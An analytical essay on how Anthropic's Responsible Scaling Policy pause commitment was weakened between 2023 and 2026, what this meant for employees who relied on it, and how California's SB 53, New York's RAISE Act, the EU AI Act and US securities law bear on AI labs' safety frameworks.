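A researcher who knows her company's safety policy by heart can still plan badly if the company drops a promise once it becomes expensive to keep. The best-documented case is Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company included in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and removed in February 2026.

### The pause promise from 2023 to 2026

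In the first version, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to meet the safety level those models required.

Under Anthropic's procedure, evaluators would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever a model's effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the tests had been too cautious, it could write new ones and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic had to put the security measures in place before resuming. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them.

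In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company described its main ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" and committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The first version also had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. It would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards wouldn't have qualified. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the argument that it was acceptable for its own models to be dangerous because other companies' models already were, saying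 this would lead to a "race to the bottom".

The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider escape clause in a footnote. Under the May 2025 wording, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so put the world at serious risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, which is close to the argument it had rejected in 2023. In the main text, Anthropic still promised to "pause training" if a new model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, and to prepare people inside the company for such pauses.

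In the current text, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | When it could proceed without the stated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | In an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Whenever a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready | If a competitor created serious risk by passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
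| 3.4 (July 2026) | If it had a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors had strong safeguards and it did not | In other cases, if it explains in a Risk Report why the benefits justify the risk |

The two remaining promises to delay are hard to trigger. The first requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and the second requires strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor that has one or soon will. Labs keep much of this information secret. Karnofsky sees these clauses mainly as a way to signal Anthropic's intentions, and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

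Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't follow. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The existing ASL-3 protections stayed in place, so Anthropic weakened only its promise about future models.

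### A broken promise or a repair

People who think Anthropic broke its word can point to how it changed the policy. It used the ordinary amendment process rather than the escape clause, and it did so before the promise had ever required it to stop. In version 3.0, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

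Williams and Freund add that the promise had made it riskier for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards, because journalists and perhaps regulators would have noticed. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that finds an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead. They also blame Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

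The case for revising the policy rests on the distorted risk assessments and security work that Karnofsky described. He had considered writing the new policy and holding it back until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He decided against this partly because he doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. METR's original proposal for such policies described a company telling its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this assumed much clearer evidence of danger than anyone is likely to have at that point. Had Anthropic invoked the clause, other labs might simply have learned that they could scrap a promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

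Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it said would have left it unable to do leading safety research. It could have kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, though they were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

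These two readings are compatible, since a company can break a promise for good reasons. Karnofsky argues persuasively that the old promise was a mistake, but that doesn't resolve the complaint from people who relied on it.

The change took about a year, from February 2025, when Karnofsky began pressing for it, to 24 February 2026, when the new version took effect. He calls the process "very long and effortful" and rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. By contrast, the company made four smaller revisions between April and July 2026. The slow pace of the larger change supports the view that publishing a commitment makes it hard to drop, although some of that year must have gone into designing the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. Still, publication only delayed the change, so an employee could have relied on the promise when planning the next few months, but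 not the next few years.

Making a promise hard to loosen also has a drawback, because authors who expect readers to hold them to every word will promise less. Karnofsky always expected the first RSP to be a rough draft, and says he would have argued for a far less ambitious one if he had known that people would treat loosening it as dishonourable.

### What a recruit could expect

Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in late 2023 because of its promise to pause. Suppose also that she had read the whole policy, including the parts about how it might change.

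A recruit had reason to expect some changes, because Anthropic had said that the policy would evolve and that the board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic had also said that it expected most updates to be incremental, and the only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. She was therefore entitled to expect either a pause when safeguards fell behind or a very unusual reason for abandoning the idea of pausing. Version 3.0 was, in Anthropic's words, a "comprehensive rewrite", and there was no such emergency. Anthropic explained the change publicly, but it could have foreseen its reason in 2023, when competition between labs was already intense.

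Someone who joined in 2025 has a weaker complaint, because she could have read the wider escape clause. But it was in a footnote, while the opening summary described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Both recruits kept some protection because Anthropic promised, in the 2025 and 2026 versions, not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. An employee who felt misled could leave and say so, but she could not recover the years she had spent there.

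The engineer may also have got part of what she wanted without the promise. On 30 November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was narrower than the 2023 promise, which covered training as well as release. Still, it counts against the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the promise because it would never hold anything back. It also means that the policy's current wording, under which the company only considers pausing, fairly described what it was prepared to do. But nobody could have predicted the date or conditions of the pause from that wording, so it would have been little help to someone planning a launch.

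### What the law requires

Williams and Freund note that frameworks like the RSP became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A voluntary text can therefore become a model for binding rules.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. They must review it at least once a year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

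The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a leading lab, which probably has more to fear from bad publicity.

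SB 53 also protects some employees from retaliation. It covers staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who report either a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel for their reports.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

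The European Union relies more on a regulator. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must write a framework, follow it, and send it to the EU's AI Office along with reports on their models. The public may get only a summary. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a far more serious threat than California's penalties.

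Federal action could still displace the American state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so Congress or the courts would have to override it. In November 2026, while proposing principles for AI legislation, Amodei wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

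A law like SB 53 makes a company follow its current safety framework but does little to stop the company from weakening it, so it would not have saved Anthropic's pause promise. If Anthropic had included the promise in the framework the law requires, it would have had to keep the promise as long as the framework contained it. But it could have removed the promise and published its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic gave its reasons anyway in February 2026, on the day the change took effect.

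Anthropic handles its statutory duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework, and in December 2026 it still described the RSP as voluntary. But California's ban on misleading statements also covers statements outside that framework. If Anthropic made a false claim in the RSP about how it controls catastrophic risk, the attorney general might be able to act on it.

### What investors add

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 meant that its readers with legal rights also included investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false claim or left out a fact needed to keep its claims from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. A listed company's other statements, including those in a safety policy, can fall under the general rule against securities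 fraud if they mislead investors, but investors who sue under that rule must show intent or recklessness.

These rules don't require a company to disclose everything it knows. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of the anti-fraud rule that deals with misleading omissions. Leaving out a fact violates that part only if it makes something the company said misleading. But an offering document must describe the main risks of the investment.

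The risk of a shareholder lawsuit could make a lab more candid about pausing. Shareholders want to know whether the company might hold back a product worth billions of dollars, so a lab could be sued if it assured them it never would but told its staff that it might. Legal risk also gives the lab's lawyers reason to dislike exact safety claims. A single exception would falsify the claim that the lab tests every model before staff use it, while hardly anything would falsify the claim that it aims to test models thoroughly.

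American courts have reinforced this incentive. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken its ethics code. Shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017, because such a code expresses aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone will obey it. If courts treat safety policies the same way, a lab will have the most legal protection when it writes its policy as a set of aspirations, which is the least useful form for its staff.

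### Whether legal force helps staff

Liability could let staff rely more on a safety document, because the company must keep the promises in it. Lawyers could instead cut the document down to what the company is already certain to do.

The first year of the RSP suggests why lawyers might want vaguer wording. Anthropic could risk publishing its list of late and incomplete evaluations because the policy was voluntary. If the same rules had been in a framework under SB 53, each lapse might have been a violation, and the attorney general might have used the list as evidence. A cautious lawyer would have replaced "every 3 months" with "regularly". That would have reduced the company's risk of penalties, but evaluators would no longer have known when their tests were due.

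The current RSP is cautiously worded. Anthropic says that it "cannot make guarantees" even on known chemical and biological weapons, where its plans nearly match its recommendations. For automated research, it promises particular projects but declines to promise a level of safety.

But the law does not explain all of this. Anthropic loosened its testing rules almost a year before California enacted SB 53, and Karnofsky also began arguing for weaker commitments before then. Keeping statutory duties in a separate document may also have protected the RSP from some cuts for legal reasons.

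The lawyers' prediction also does badly on scope. Williams and Freund point out that in version 3.0 Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories and removed its references to cyber operations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers them. The legal document is broader on these subjects because the legislature chose the list and the company couldn't shorten it. An employee who works on cyber risk and wants to know what the company has committed to should therefore start with the compliance framework.

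The severity threshold also differs, as it does between OpenAI's two frameworks. SB 53 sets it at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In the RSP, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. In 2023 its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

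Legal force also changes who decides what an unclear sentence means. In its 2025 RSP, Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would settle unintended ambiguities, and that the company would then try to clarify the text. An employee could ask that officer and get an answer. If the framework is legally binding, the attorney general and ultimately a court may disagree with that answer.

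In an early dispute under SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group said the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

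A campaign group's allegation doesn't establish a breach, and OpenAI's reading may be the intended one. But the two readings would have required different work from its safety staff before the launch, much as the two readings of ASL-3 security did at Anthropic. An ambiguous sentence can protect a company in court, but the people preparing a model for release need to know beforehand what it means. The threat of a penalty gave outsiders a reason to press OpenAI for its interpretation, and the company had to state one in public. Writing that interpretation into the framework before the model was ready would have helped its staff more.
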